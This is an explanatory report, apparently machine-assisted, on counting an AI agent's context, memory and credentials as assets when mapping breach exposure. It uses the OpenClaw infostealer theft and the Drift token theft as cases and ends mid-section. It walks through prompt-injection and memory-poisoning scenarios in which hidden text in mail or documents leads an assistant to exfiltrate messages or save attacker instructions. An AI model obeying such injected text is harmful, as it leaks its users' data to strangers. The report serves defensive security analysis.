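# Counting an AI agent as an asset when mapping what a compromise exposes

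## What an AI agent holds and how exposure is mapped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a mailbox, open a file or send a message, and it uses each result to choose the next step. Companies connect agents to mail, documents, code and customer records, so their security teams have to work out everything an attacker could read, change or use after a given compromise of an agent. This is the agent's exposure, often called the blast radius.

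Teams usually measure exposure by listing the systems an agent can reach. They need that list, but it may be incomplete. An agent also holds the text in front of the model, the notes it has saved and the keys it uses, all of which attackers can steal or alter. Security writers disagree about whether these contents are a new kind of target or files and passwords that a careful team would have listed anyway.

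### One assistant, part by part

A company might give its staff an AI assistant for mail and documents. An employee could ask it to find last month's contract, summarise the thread about it and draft a reply. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, divides such a system into an application, one or more models, the tools and services that the application calls, and external storage for long-term memory. Anyone mapping exposure has to find three things in this system.

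| | What it contains | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Standing instructions, the employee's request, opened mail and files, tool results | In the running application, which sends it to the model at each step | One run, though a saved conversation can carry it further | The developer, the employee, and anyone whose mail or document the assistant opens |
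| Persistent memory | Preferences, facts about the employee's work, summaries of old conversations | In a database or in files | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | The employee and the assistant, and through the assistant anyone whose text it reads |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens for mail, documents and other services | In configuration files, a secrets vault or the vendor's platform | Until they expire or someone revokes them | Administrators, and the employee when she connects a service |

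The context is all the text the model has in front of it during one run. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step of an agent as a draw from the model:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here aₜ is the next action, f is the model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and results in the same task, and Mₜ is the persistent memory. Everything that steers the action appears to the right of the bar, including a stranger's email, which becomes part of Trₜ₋₁ as soon as the assistant opens it. Nothing in the sampling step itself marks the employee's words as instructions and the stranger's as only data.

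When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, applications shorten it. *Agent memory*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, distinguishes this shortening from durable memory. Shortening determines what smaller version of the conversation goes into the next model call, while durable memory determines what stays available after the session ends. The article also notes that a mistaken conclusion can remain in the shortened version after the material behind it is gone, which matters to an investigator.

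Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent saves and loads again in later sessions. Cloudflare's developer tools put this memory in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request, and keep the conversation history separate. A saved note can therefore appear alongside the developer's own instructions. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with mail and documents, uses classifiers to look for planted instructions before it saves anything. Saved notes fall under the same security and compliance policies as other mailbox data, and an audit log records each update. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that vector databases, a common store for agent memory, often only mark a record as deleted and need a resource-intensive clean-up to remove it.

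A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. A mail assistant often holds an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The formula above has no term for credentials because the application can attach the token when it calls the mail service, without showing it to the model. But *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) warns that agents often reuse credentials from their context, memory or tool responses, even where nobody meant to pass those credentials on. Gathering credentials for many services in one place is called credential aggregation. An assistant connected to ten services, for example, may hold ten tokens.

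MCP servers and skills are add-ons that enlarge all three of an agent's holdings. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. Either can bring new text into the agent's context and may need its own keys.

### Drawing the map

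An asset, in security work, is something whose theft, alteration or loss is a harm to be counted in its own right. An attack graph is a diagram whose nodes are accounts, machines, secrets or conditions, and whose edges are ways to get from one to another. For the mail assistant a small one has four nodes:

outside sender → assistant → mailbox
outside sender → assistant → document library

The map has an edge into the assistant because anybody can send the employee an email and the assistant will read it. The assistant also holds a token for each service, which gives it an edge to each one. On a map that shows only what an attacker can reach, the mailbox and the library count as the exposure, and the assistant is just a path to them.

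An attacker can use the edge from the outside sender through prompt injection, which is text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker sends a company an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asks the mail assistant to summarise the thread, it instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out. The assistant acts with the employee's permissions, which makes it a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An instruction inside a document may be legitimate if an authorised person put it there, so Siu and colleagues count an indirect injection only when the agent follows an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

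The reach-only map does well on this example. What left the company was mail, and the mailbox was on the list.

The map does less well on a hypothetical scenario in Microsoft's article, which the company bases on vulnerability reports from outside researchers. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, a message triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. Any list of reachable systems would include the calendar, so the map correctly shows what was lost. But it leaves out the saved note that keeps the loss going, which can remain after both the document and the conversation are gone. Adding the assistant's memory as a node, with edges to and from the assistant, would show this.

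Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's persistent memory. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says that a prompt injection's effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

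### The claim, and the catalogues that support it

This section examines the claim that an agent's context, memory and credentials are assets, and so a target apart from the systems the agent can reach. Microsoft's engineering guidance *Manage agentic memory safety* makes the case for memory most plainly. It tells organisations to treat memory as "both high-value data and a control plane", meaning the part of a system that governs how the rest behaves. An attacker might steal memory because it can hold, in one place, what an employee typed into the chat and what the assistant concluded from her mail, or alter it because a note saved today can change which tools the assistant picks next month. The guidance also tells builders to block credentials, payment data and government identity numbers from memory altogether, which makes sense only if someone might read the store without permission.

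Others have also started to count agents as assets. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of Intel argue for an asset-centric approach to threat modelling as AI turns into agents that act on behalf of users and systems. *Agent Memory and Context Poisoning*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, lists the agent and its memory among the assets that such poisoning affects.

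The two public catalogues that security teams are most likely to consult already have entries for agent contents. The American non-profit MITRE has maintained one of them, *ATLAS*, a list of attack techniques against AI systems, since 2020. Its July 2026 release includes AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), in which an attacker manipulates the context of an agent's model to "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". MITRE divides the entry into Memory, which covers changes that last across future chat sessions, and Thread, which covers instructions that last for the rest of one conversation. Thread instructions may reach several people if they share a channel with the agent.

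Neighbouring entries deal with the agent's configuration, the files that fix its instructions, its tools and its safety settings:

- Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers malicious changes to those files. Such changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration.
- Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) covers the theft of keys and tokens from them. MITRE notes that secure vaults exist but that developers often put credentials in less protected places for convenience.
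- Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) covers reconnaissance: which data sources and tools an agent has, and what sets it running. An attacker can sometimes find out simply by asking the agent.

MITRE also grades the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. These entries are all graded Demonstrated. Exfiltration through an agent's tools, which uses the agent to get data out, is graded Realized. By MITRE's grading, then, there is stronger evidence for attacks that use an agent as a route than for attacks that target the agent itself.

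OWASP's counterpart is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts, and it was still the current edition in late November 2026. Its sixth entry, ASI06, is titled Memory & Context Poisoning, though a release-candidate slide in a deck by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, has "Injection" instead of "Poisoning". Sotiropoulos describes the entry as covering attackers who poison memory, context windows or the document stores an agent searches, to plant false knowledge or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the co-lead of ASI06 argues that teams should scrutinise retained context as they already do credentials.

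ASI06 covers writing into the agent, while theft falls under other categories. Sotiropoulos describes one case under ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, on the agentic list, in which a powerful token leaks from one agent to a less privileged one during a handoff. The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has a category for "hidden context exposure", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

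A catalogue entry shows that practitioners regard something as a target, but not that it needs a new kind of node on a map. MITRE's text gives some support to both views. MITRE says attackers steal credentials from an agent's configuration because they open sensitive systems outside the agent, which is an argument about reach. It also calls agents a valuable target in its description of lateral movement, the stage in which an attacker spreads from one system to others, but this argument is about reach too, since the reason given is that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

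### The reply: a service account with some files

A sceptic can accept that all these attacks are real and still argue that they call for nothing new. Organisations have run unattended programs for decades, each with a service account (an account for a program rather than a person), a few secrets and some files. On this view, an agent is another such program. Its token is a secret, its memory is a file or a database record, and existing attack graphs have nodes for accounts, secrets and files. If a team left the memory file off its map, the sceptic would say the team made a mapping mistake and should correct it.

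Much of the technical literature supports this. OWASP's threat guide notes that agents often operate under machine accounts, service identities and API keys. Siu and colleagues include in their model a graph of who may access or influence what, which they say corresponds to the access control of databases and operating systems. Mailbox policy governs Copilot's memories. MITRE's entry on agents that run on a user's own machine states the reach-only view almost as a definition, saying that attackers who control such an agent "effectively gain the same level of access as the agent".

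The sceptic can also answer the point about control planes, because ordinary files routinely steer privileged programs. Anyone who can edit a script that an administrator's account runs every night can act as that administrator, and a well-made attack graph has an edge for it.

The reply is weakest on who can write. File permissions determine who can change a script, but they don't settle who can influence an agent's memory, because the agent does the writing and may act on text from someone with no permissions at all. MITRE attributes memory's vulnerability to this: users control it through normal conversation, so an attacker can fill it through prompt injection. Permissions are also not enough in the formal model. To judge whether an action is secure, Siu and colleagues need the permission graph and five other things: the request, the record of the task, the memory, the state of the outside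 systems and the set of authenticated sources. To decide whether an attack has occurred, a defender must also know which input caused the action, and they concede that there may be no perfect way to find out.

A sceptic would say that this calls for a new edge rather than a new node. An edge marked "can put text in front of" would run from the outside sender to the assistant, and the ordinary write permission would run from the assistant to its memory. That seems to capture the path, but almost everyone in the world can put text in front of a mail assistant, so the edge is nearly always present and helps little in deciding which agents to worry about. The remaining dispute is narrower than either side's slogan suggests, and it depends on what attackers and researchers have actually done to agents.

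### Four questions for every case

Four questions, put to each published case in the same form, separate the claim from the reply.

1. *Was something taken from the agent or written into it?* The repairs differ. A team can replace a stolen token within minutes, but to undo an altered memory it has to know what the memory looked like before, which is why Microsoft's guidance asks for enough history to roll changes back. In some cases the answer is neither. The assistant that mailed out a thread lost nothing of its own, and cases like it count in favour of the reach-only map.

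2. *Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss?* The fair test is the list a competent team would have drawn up before the incident. Stolen mail passes it. A stolen note about something the employee mentioned only in the chat does not.

3. *Would revoking the agent's access have ended the harm?* Revoking means cancelling the agent's tokens and cutting it off from its services. That stops a thief who is using a copied token. It cannot call back copied text, but neither could it call back copied mail, so a "no" supports the claim only where the thing that outlasted the revocation belonged to the agent. Poisoned memory is the awkward case: the harm pauses while the agent is cut off and can start again if the team restores access without cleaning the memory.

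4. *Would an ordinary account, machine or file node have captured it?* This is the sceptic's test. A token that sits in a configuration file passes easily, as a secret in a file. If a list of reachable systems would have missed the loss but an ordinary node would have caught it, the team's map was too small and its tools were good enough. The stronger conclusion, that an agent needs a node of a new kind, requires a loss that both would have missed.

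## The theft of one user's OpenClaw files

In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware on one person's computer had copied the files of the AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can work with their messages, files and calendar. It first appeared in November 2025, was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the time of the theft, according to The Hacker News.

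The malware was an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, browser cookies and valuable files from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that has been around since late 2018. The malware took the agent's files from the infected computer, and Hudson Rock describes no attack on the agent or its model.

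### What the malware took

The first file was OpenClaw's configuration, which contained the victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and a token for the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages and passes them to the agent. According to Hudson Rock, a thief with the token could connect to the agent remotely if the gateway's port was exposed, or could pose as the victim's client in requests to the gateway. Hudson Rock's earlier post, *ClawdBot* (2026), warned that someone with this token could run commands on the victim's machine. Hudson Rock does not report whether this victim's port was exposed. It may well have been, since the security firm SecurityScorecard had found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations.

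The second file held the device's private key. To connect to the OpenClaw gateway, a device has to sign a random value from the gateway, which proves that it holds the key. A thief with a copy could sign as the victim's device. Hudson Rock says this could "potentially" get the thief past checks for trusted devices and into encrypted logs or paired cloud services. If the owner has also set a gateway token, the key alone isn't enough, because the connection closes if the token doesn't match. This thief had both the key and the token, but would still have needed a way to reach the gateway.

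The malware also took the file of standing instructions that sets the agent's manner and limits. These instructions might help a thief guess which requests the agent would carry out without asking first, though that would be of little use to a thief who couldn't already send it requests. Hudson Rock cites a line in the file telling the agent to be bold with internal actions, such as reading and organising, and concludes that the memory files "likely" contain daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events. The line is weak evidence about this user, who may never have changed it, because almost the same line appears in an earlier copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starter text for this file. OpenClaw has since removed the line from the template.

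The stolen files also included the agent's memory files, which a thief can exploit just by reading them, without an open port or a working key. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), a page of documentation from the month before the theft, describes a plain-text daily log and an optional file of selected long-term notes. OpenClaw was only about three months old, so the victim can't have built up more than about three months of either. How much the files contained is unknown. They could have held a great deal of private material or only a few lines about preferred file formats.

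Hudson Rock observed that the malware had copied these files, and it published screenshots of several of them. It inferred what a thief could do with them. Its largest claim, that the files could lead to a "total compromise of the user's digital identity", rests on an automated risk assessment by its own AI system, Enki, and the firm reports no actual use of the stolen material. Hudson Rock also sells services against infostealers, and its January post, which predicted thefts of this kind, ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. This commercial interest is a good reason to discount its talk of stolen "souls", but not to doubt its list of files.

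### Did the malware go looking for an agent?

The malware probably wasn't targeting OpenClaw specifically, although Hudson Rock's wording doesn't rule it out. The firm says the malware had no module for OpenClaw and used a broad routine that collected sensitive file types and folders with particular names. It gives OpenClaw's own folder name as an example. If that name was on the malware's list, somebody had put it there. But the firm also says the malware may have been looking for ordinary secrets and taken the agent's files "inadvertently", and it did not publish the list.

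Press reports differed on whether the malware targeted OpenClaw. SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files* reported that it had not specifically done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* said criminals were apparently "actively hunting" for OpenClaw's secrets, but reported later in the article that the malware was not designed for that purpose.

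Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would soon write modules for agents, and within months they had done so for coding assistants. In May, Vincent and Rousseau described what they called the first infostealer built to take API keys from such assistants, in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (2026). In August, the security firm SOCRadar analysed Kynx, an infostealer that criminals rent by subscription. According to Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026), it has a dedicated module for eight AI and developer tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The module collects more than keys, because for several of these tools it copies the local database of session and workspace data.

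The clearest sign of a deliberate change is an update to one malware family, Aoki. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reported Symantec's finding that early versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but not from AI tools. Newer versions take the credential and session files of Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A week later Boero (2026), in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, reported that Check Point had identified an infostealer it calls Aokigahara, which has similar targets.

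Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that this spread so quickly because many infostealers work from a list of folders and file names that the operator can update remotely. Adding an agent may take one new entry and no new malware. Rubín leads a research team at Gen, which sells protection against infostealers. The team found entries for Claude, Codex, Cursor and several other tools. Over three months, Gen's software detected two of the malware families involved, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of its Windows users. The counts for the two families may overlap, and they include detections whether or not anything was stolen. Rubín doesn't name OpenClaw as a target, so the evidence for deliberate theft is strong for coding agents but still thin for OpenClaw, the personal assistant in Hudson Rock's case.

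Most of the thieves seem to want the credentials. Symantec's researchers say that a criminal can resell a stolen AI key or run up usage on the victim's account. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) describes thieves who used stolen Claude sessions to spend the victims' paid allowances. However, AI platforms account for only about 5% of the secrets that the security firm Wiz found infostealers had taken, compared with 46% for Amazon's cloud service (IntelFusions, *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds*, 2026).

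Rubín found that infostealers collect prompt histories and conversation databases, among other data. It is much less clear what the thieves do with them. Someone's notes take longer to turn into money than a key, because a person has to read them and think of a use. Language models may be reducing that work. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes malware that uses them to rank stolen data by how much money it could bring in, then sends its operator an assessment of each victim.

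### The four questions, file by file

The four questions get different answers for different files.

| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Taken | Yes, the systems it opens through the agent | Yes, for further use | Yes, a secret in a file |
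| Device key | Taken | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, once the owner pairs the device under a new key | Yes, a secret in a file |
| Standing instructions | Taken | No, though default text is a small loss | No | Yes, a file |
| Memory files | Taken | Only where they repeat mail, events or documents | No | Yes, a file |

On the second question, the memory files are the only serious gap, because they can hold things the user mentioned only in conversation. Agents like OpenClaw do have this gap, but it is unknown whether this victim's files contained anything of the kind.

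The fourth column goes entirely to the sceptic. The compromised thing here was a computer, and everything the thief took from the agent was a file on its disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* draws the boundary in the same place: any process that can read the disk can read the agent's saved conversations, so owners should treat access to the disk as the boundary of trust. A map with one node for the laptop and one for each sensitive file would have shown the whole loss. (Hudson Rock's January post also warned that an attacker able to write to these files could change the agent's behaviour, but nobody reported that here.)

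### Keys can be changed, memories can't

The owner of a stolen credential can make the copy useless without finding the thief. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* lists the steps: stopping the gateway and closing off outside access, replacing the gateway token and the keys for connected services, then checking the logs and recent conversations for signs of misuse.

Credentials also expire on their own. The identity company Okta examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines, which a criminal channel gave away in August 2026. The data included 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services, of which only 164 had not expired. But 9,213 of the 9,829 Google tokens were still unexpired, so expiry is not a reliable safeguard against stolen credentials being used.

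Replacing a key doesn't undo what the thief did in the meantime. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits to one stolen key. Replacing the key may not disconnect the thief either. According to GitLab's April advisory *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026), replacing a device token in OpenClaw did not end connections that were already open, so a thief could have stayed connected if the owner changed the token but left the gateway running. Stopping the gateway first, as OpenClaw's instructions say, avoids this.

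Memory is different because its value to a thief doesn't depend on any service. A note that the user is looking for another job, or is in a dispute with a relative, stays useful as long as it is true and somebody wants it kept private. OpenClaw's instructions have no step for notes a thief has already copied, and it's hard to see what such a step could be. The owner usually still has the original, though, and can read it to learn what the thief knows and whom to warn.

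A single file can hold both secrets that can be changed and information that can't. People paste passwords into conversations, and an agent may save them. After a theft, someone has to search the memory files for every secret that can still be changed. Only measures taken before the theft can protect the rest. Rubín advises keeping less on the machine and keeping secrets out of prompts.

### Nobody can recall a stolen mailbox either

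An agent's memory can't be taken back once it has been copied, but the same is true of other data, so this is not a reason to treat memory as a special asset. Copied mail can't be taken back either, and a copied browser profile permanently exposes its owner's searches and visits. Credentials can also contain personal details that stay exposed after the credentials expire. Okta found a readable name, phone number, email address or similar detail in 17.7% of the 44,791 tokens of one common type in its batch.

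Three other differences are worth testing. The first is that an agent's memory is condensed. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, which describes a later and more elaborate version than the February victim had, describes a short file on the user's preferences, relationships and current projects, and a background process that moves useful material from the daily notes into long-term memory. A thief who steals a mailbox has to search it for all that. But a language model can do the search with little effort from the thief, so the advantage of stealing condensed memory probably won't last.

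Rubín puts more weight on the combination of access and context. A stolen cookie gives access to an account, while an agent's files may also show whose account it is, what that person is working on and which other systems are within reach. That is true, and it saves a thief time. But a mailbox combines the two just as well, since it holds its owner's correspondence and receives the password-reset links for their other accounts.

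The remaining difference, which Hudson Rock points out, is that OpenClaw keeps its files in plain text, while browsers encrypt saved passwords. This difference is real but small, because infostealers already get into browsers' encrypted password stores. Google added stronger encryption to Chrome in 2024, but Okta notes that infostealer developers soon found ways around it.

The comparison with a mailbox holds up well, but it is awkward for anyone defending the reach-only map. Security teams list the mailbox as an asset because a stolen copy does lasting harm, whatever happens to the password afterwards. A stolen copy of an agent's memory can do the same harm, yet the reach-only map leaves it out.

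## The theft of tokens from the Drift chat agent

The OpenClaw files came from one person's computer, and nobody has reported any use of them. In August 2025 attackers stole credentials that Salesloft, a sales software company, was keeping for hundreds of other companies, and used them to copy customer records on a large scale. The credentials belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Salesloft had bought Drift's maker the year before, according to The Record.

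Drift chats with a website's visitors and turns the conversations into sales leads. Many businesses keep their leads in Salesforce, a service for customer records, so they gave Drift an OAuth token for their Salesforce account. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that customers could also connect Drift to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. A visitor may start a chat when no employee is around to log in, so Drift had to keep the tokens and use them unattended.

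### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Google's threat analysts described the theft on 26 August 2025, before anyone could say how the attackers had got the tokens. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later worked that out for Salesloft, and its findings appear in the *Trust Center*, the security page of the merged company Clari/Salesloft. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They searched for secrets and copied some that Salesloft kept in its programs' settings. Then they got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's closing summary doesn't either.

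The attackers used the tokens to access customers' Salesforce instances from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers first counted a customer's records and then exported them. They took support cases, business accounts, sales opportunities and user records, which included names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. They also deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

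On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesloft believed then that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google announced that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesforce cut off Drift's access to Salesforce and to Slack, which Salesforce owns.

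Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, which includes suspicious activity in the roughly two weeks after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. Revoking the tokens protected customers' Salesforce records, but Salesloft still had to deal with the intruder in its own systems.

### How one breach became hundreds

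Each customer had made a small decision, to connect a chat agent to its customer records. Salesloft held the result of all those decisions together. This is credential aggregation at a vendor, as opposed to the secrets that agents keep on users' own machines, and it worked in the attackers' favour step by step:

1. Hundreds of organisations each gave Drift a token, and Drift kept the tokens in one cloud environment.
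2. The attackers only had to break into one company. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft opened the way to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.
3. The customers' tokens worked outside Drift. With them, the attackers needed neither a password nor a flaw in Salesforce.
4. The same types of record exist at one Salesforce customer after another. The attackers wrote a Python tool that automated the theft for each organisation.

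A customer could do little about the first two steps but had some chance of catching the third. Genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of internet addresses, so a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect. If a customer had accepted Drift's token only from those addresses, the stolen copy would have been much less useful. Clari/Salesloft now recommends such restrictions for connections between Clari and Salesforce.

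For this part of the breach, a list of Drift's connections was a good guide to what was exposed. The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. In Google Workspace, the attackers could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift. Sophos also had to ask its own suppliers whether they used Drift, because a supplier's connection could also expose Sophos's data.

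Such a list has to record what each token permits, though, which can be much more than the product needs. Drift's job was to produce sales leads, but one of the queries that Google published requested up to 10,000 support cases.

### The keys inside the stolen records

The attackers seem to have wanted the customer records mainly for the credentials inside them. After copying the data, they searched it for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud, credentials to private company networks, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. People put these credentials in support tickets when they need help with a broken system, and the tickets stay in Salesforce long after the problem is solved.

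This opened a second round of exposure. Suppose a customer of a software company pastes a cloud key into a support ticket:

Drift's token → software company's Salesforce → support ticket → cloud key → customer's cloud account

The software company's list of Drift's connections would end at Salesforce. It would omit the cloud account at the end of the path, which has no direct connection to Drift and whose owner may never have heard of Drift.

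Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them and replaced them all. But it could do this only for its own tokens, so it had to ask customers to replace any other credentials they had shared in support tickets, as CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* reported.

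It is unclear how much damage the second round did. In the investigations it had under way in late August 2025, Mandiant had not seen the attackers use the credentials they had found. That was only days after the theft, and a key can work for years if nobody replaces it.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. The company had offered an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some users, and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

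Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached an internal environment. There the attacker decrypted settings that Vercel's customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. Vercel advised customers to replace any keys, tokens and database credentials among them. Context.ai's list of connections would have ended at the employee's Google account, several steps before these secrets. Vercel's list would have left out Context.ai unless somebody had checked which applications its employees had authorised.

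### Composio in May 2026

The closest parallel to Drift is Composio, a platform that connects AI agents to other services. According to its *Two questions every security review asks us*, an agent sends Composio a request with a Composio key, and Composio attaches the user's credential just before the request goes to the outside service. The agent doesn't need to hold the user's token, which helps if the agent leaks, but one vendor ends up holding the tokens of a great many users. In May 2026 an attacker broke in, and Composio (2026) counted 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others. These made up about 0.3% of its active connections, so it must have had well over a million. As with Drift, the harm passed down the chain. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the leak included GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers, although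 nobody had broken into Hyperagent.

The attacker got in a different way this time, through an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failures. The attacker then abused the tool to reach the systems that automatically repair connections. Composio doesn't say whether the attacker manipulated the tool's model or exploited an ordinary software flaw. Composio also found that the attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into systems that log people in by emailing them a link. A mailbox token can therefore give access to systems that aren't listed in its permissions.

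### Would any token store have served?

Nobody manipulated Drift's model, which is a strong objection to counting the theft as evidence about agents. The attackers went through a code repository and a cloud environment, and would have done the same if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens behind it. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, as SecurityWeek (2025) reported. That fairly describes how the attackers got in, but Drift's environment held the tokens. Salesloft said the incident had not affected the other AI agents it sold, which wrote emails and researched accounts. They kept working on data they had already received while Salesforce was disconnected.

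Other integration vendors had similar incidents. In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity and revoked the tokens of Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Google counted more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, according to the security firm Mitiga. In June 2026, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the integration service of Klue, a company that sells research on competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) explains that the code collected customers' Salesforce tokens. This is nearly the same route as the one through Salesloft, although no agent appears in Klue's account.

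Security specialists knew about this problem before the Drift breach. In June 2025, Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack described attackers who move between systems using access that a user already has. He is credited with the term "authorization sprawl" for the conditions that make this possible. Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni called the abuse of OAuth tokens a long-known blind spot, and was surprised mainly by the scale and discipline of the Drift thefts.

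The objection is right about how the theft worked. But being an agent product may have affected how many tokens there were to steal and how much each one allowed. An agent becomes more useful with every service it can act in, so its users have a reason to connect more services and grant broad permissions. The Vercel employee's "Allow All" fits this pattern, and Composio's whole business depends on it. Agent vendors plausibly hold more tokens, or broader ones, than comparable ordinary vendors, but none of these incidents shows that they do, and Gainsight and Klue collected valuable tokens without needing an agent.

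There's little sign that the attackers wanted anything from the Drift agent besides its tokens. In its statements, Salesloft doesn't report that they stole Drift's chat conversations or changed its instructions. At one point it did tell customers to treat Drift's integrations "and related data" as potentially compromised, so it remains possible that conversations were taken too.

### The four questions for Drift

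| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens | Taken from the agent's platform | Yes, the services they open | Yes, for further use | Yes, a store of secrets at a vendor |
| Salesforce records and mail | Taken through the agent's tokens | Yes | No, copies remain | Yes, a database and a mailbox |
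| Secrets inside the records | Taken through the agent's tokens | No, only the system that held them | No, each needs replacing separately | Yes, a secret in a database |

Revoking the credentials was harder than it looks in the table, because the method depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself, but customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves, inside that service. Composio had the same trouble with most API keys and asked more than 50 outside providers to help. It also warned that deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily cancel the token at the service that had issued it.

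The only "no" in the second column is for the secrets inside the records, and it gives little support to the claim that an agent's contents are assets in their own right. Those secrets were in the customers' Salesforce accounts, not in Drift, and an attacker with a stolen employee password could have found them there too. The list failed because it stopped after one step. A team could correct it with ordinary nodes by searching the connected records for keys and adding an edge for each one it finds. Larsen and colleagues recommended such a search to the victims after the theft. A team that runs one beforehand can also delete the keys.

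## Secrets stored by agent skills, tool servers and coding assistants

Drift's tokens were stored in a vendor's cloud, but personal agents and coding assistants keep many of their credentials on the user's computer, where keys can accumulate without anyone intending it. Since 2025, several teams have counted the secrets these tools leak.

### How one computer comes to hold so many keys

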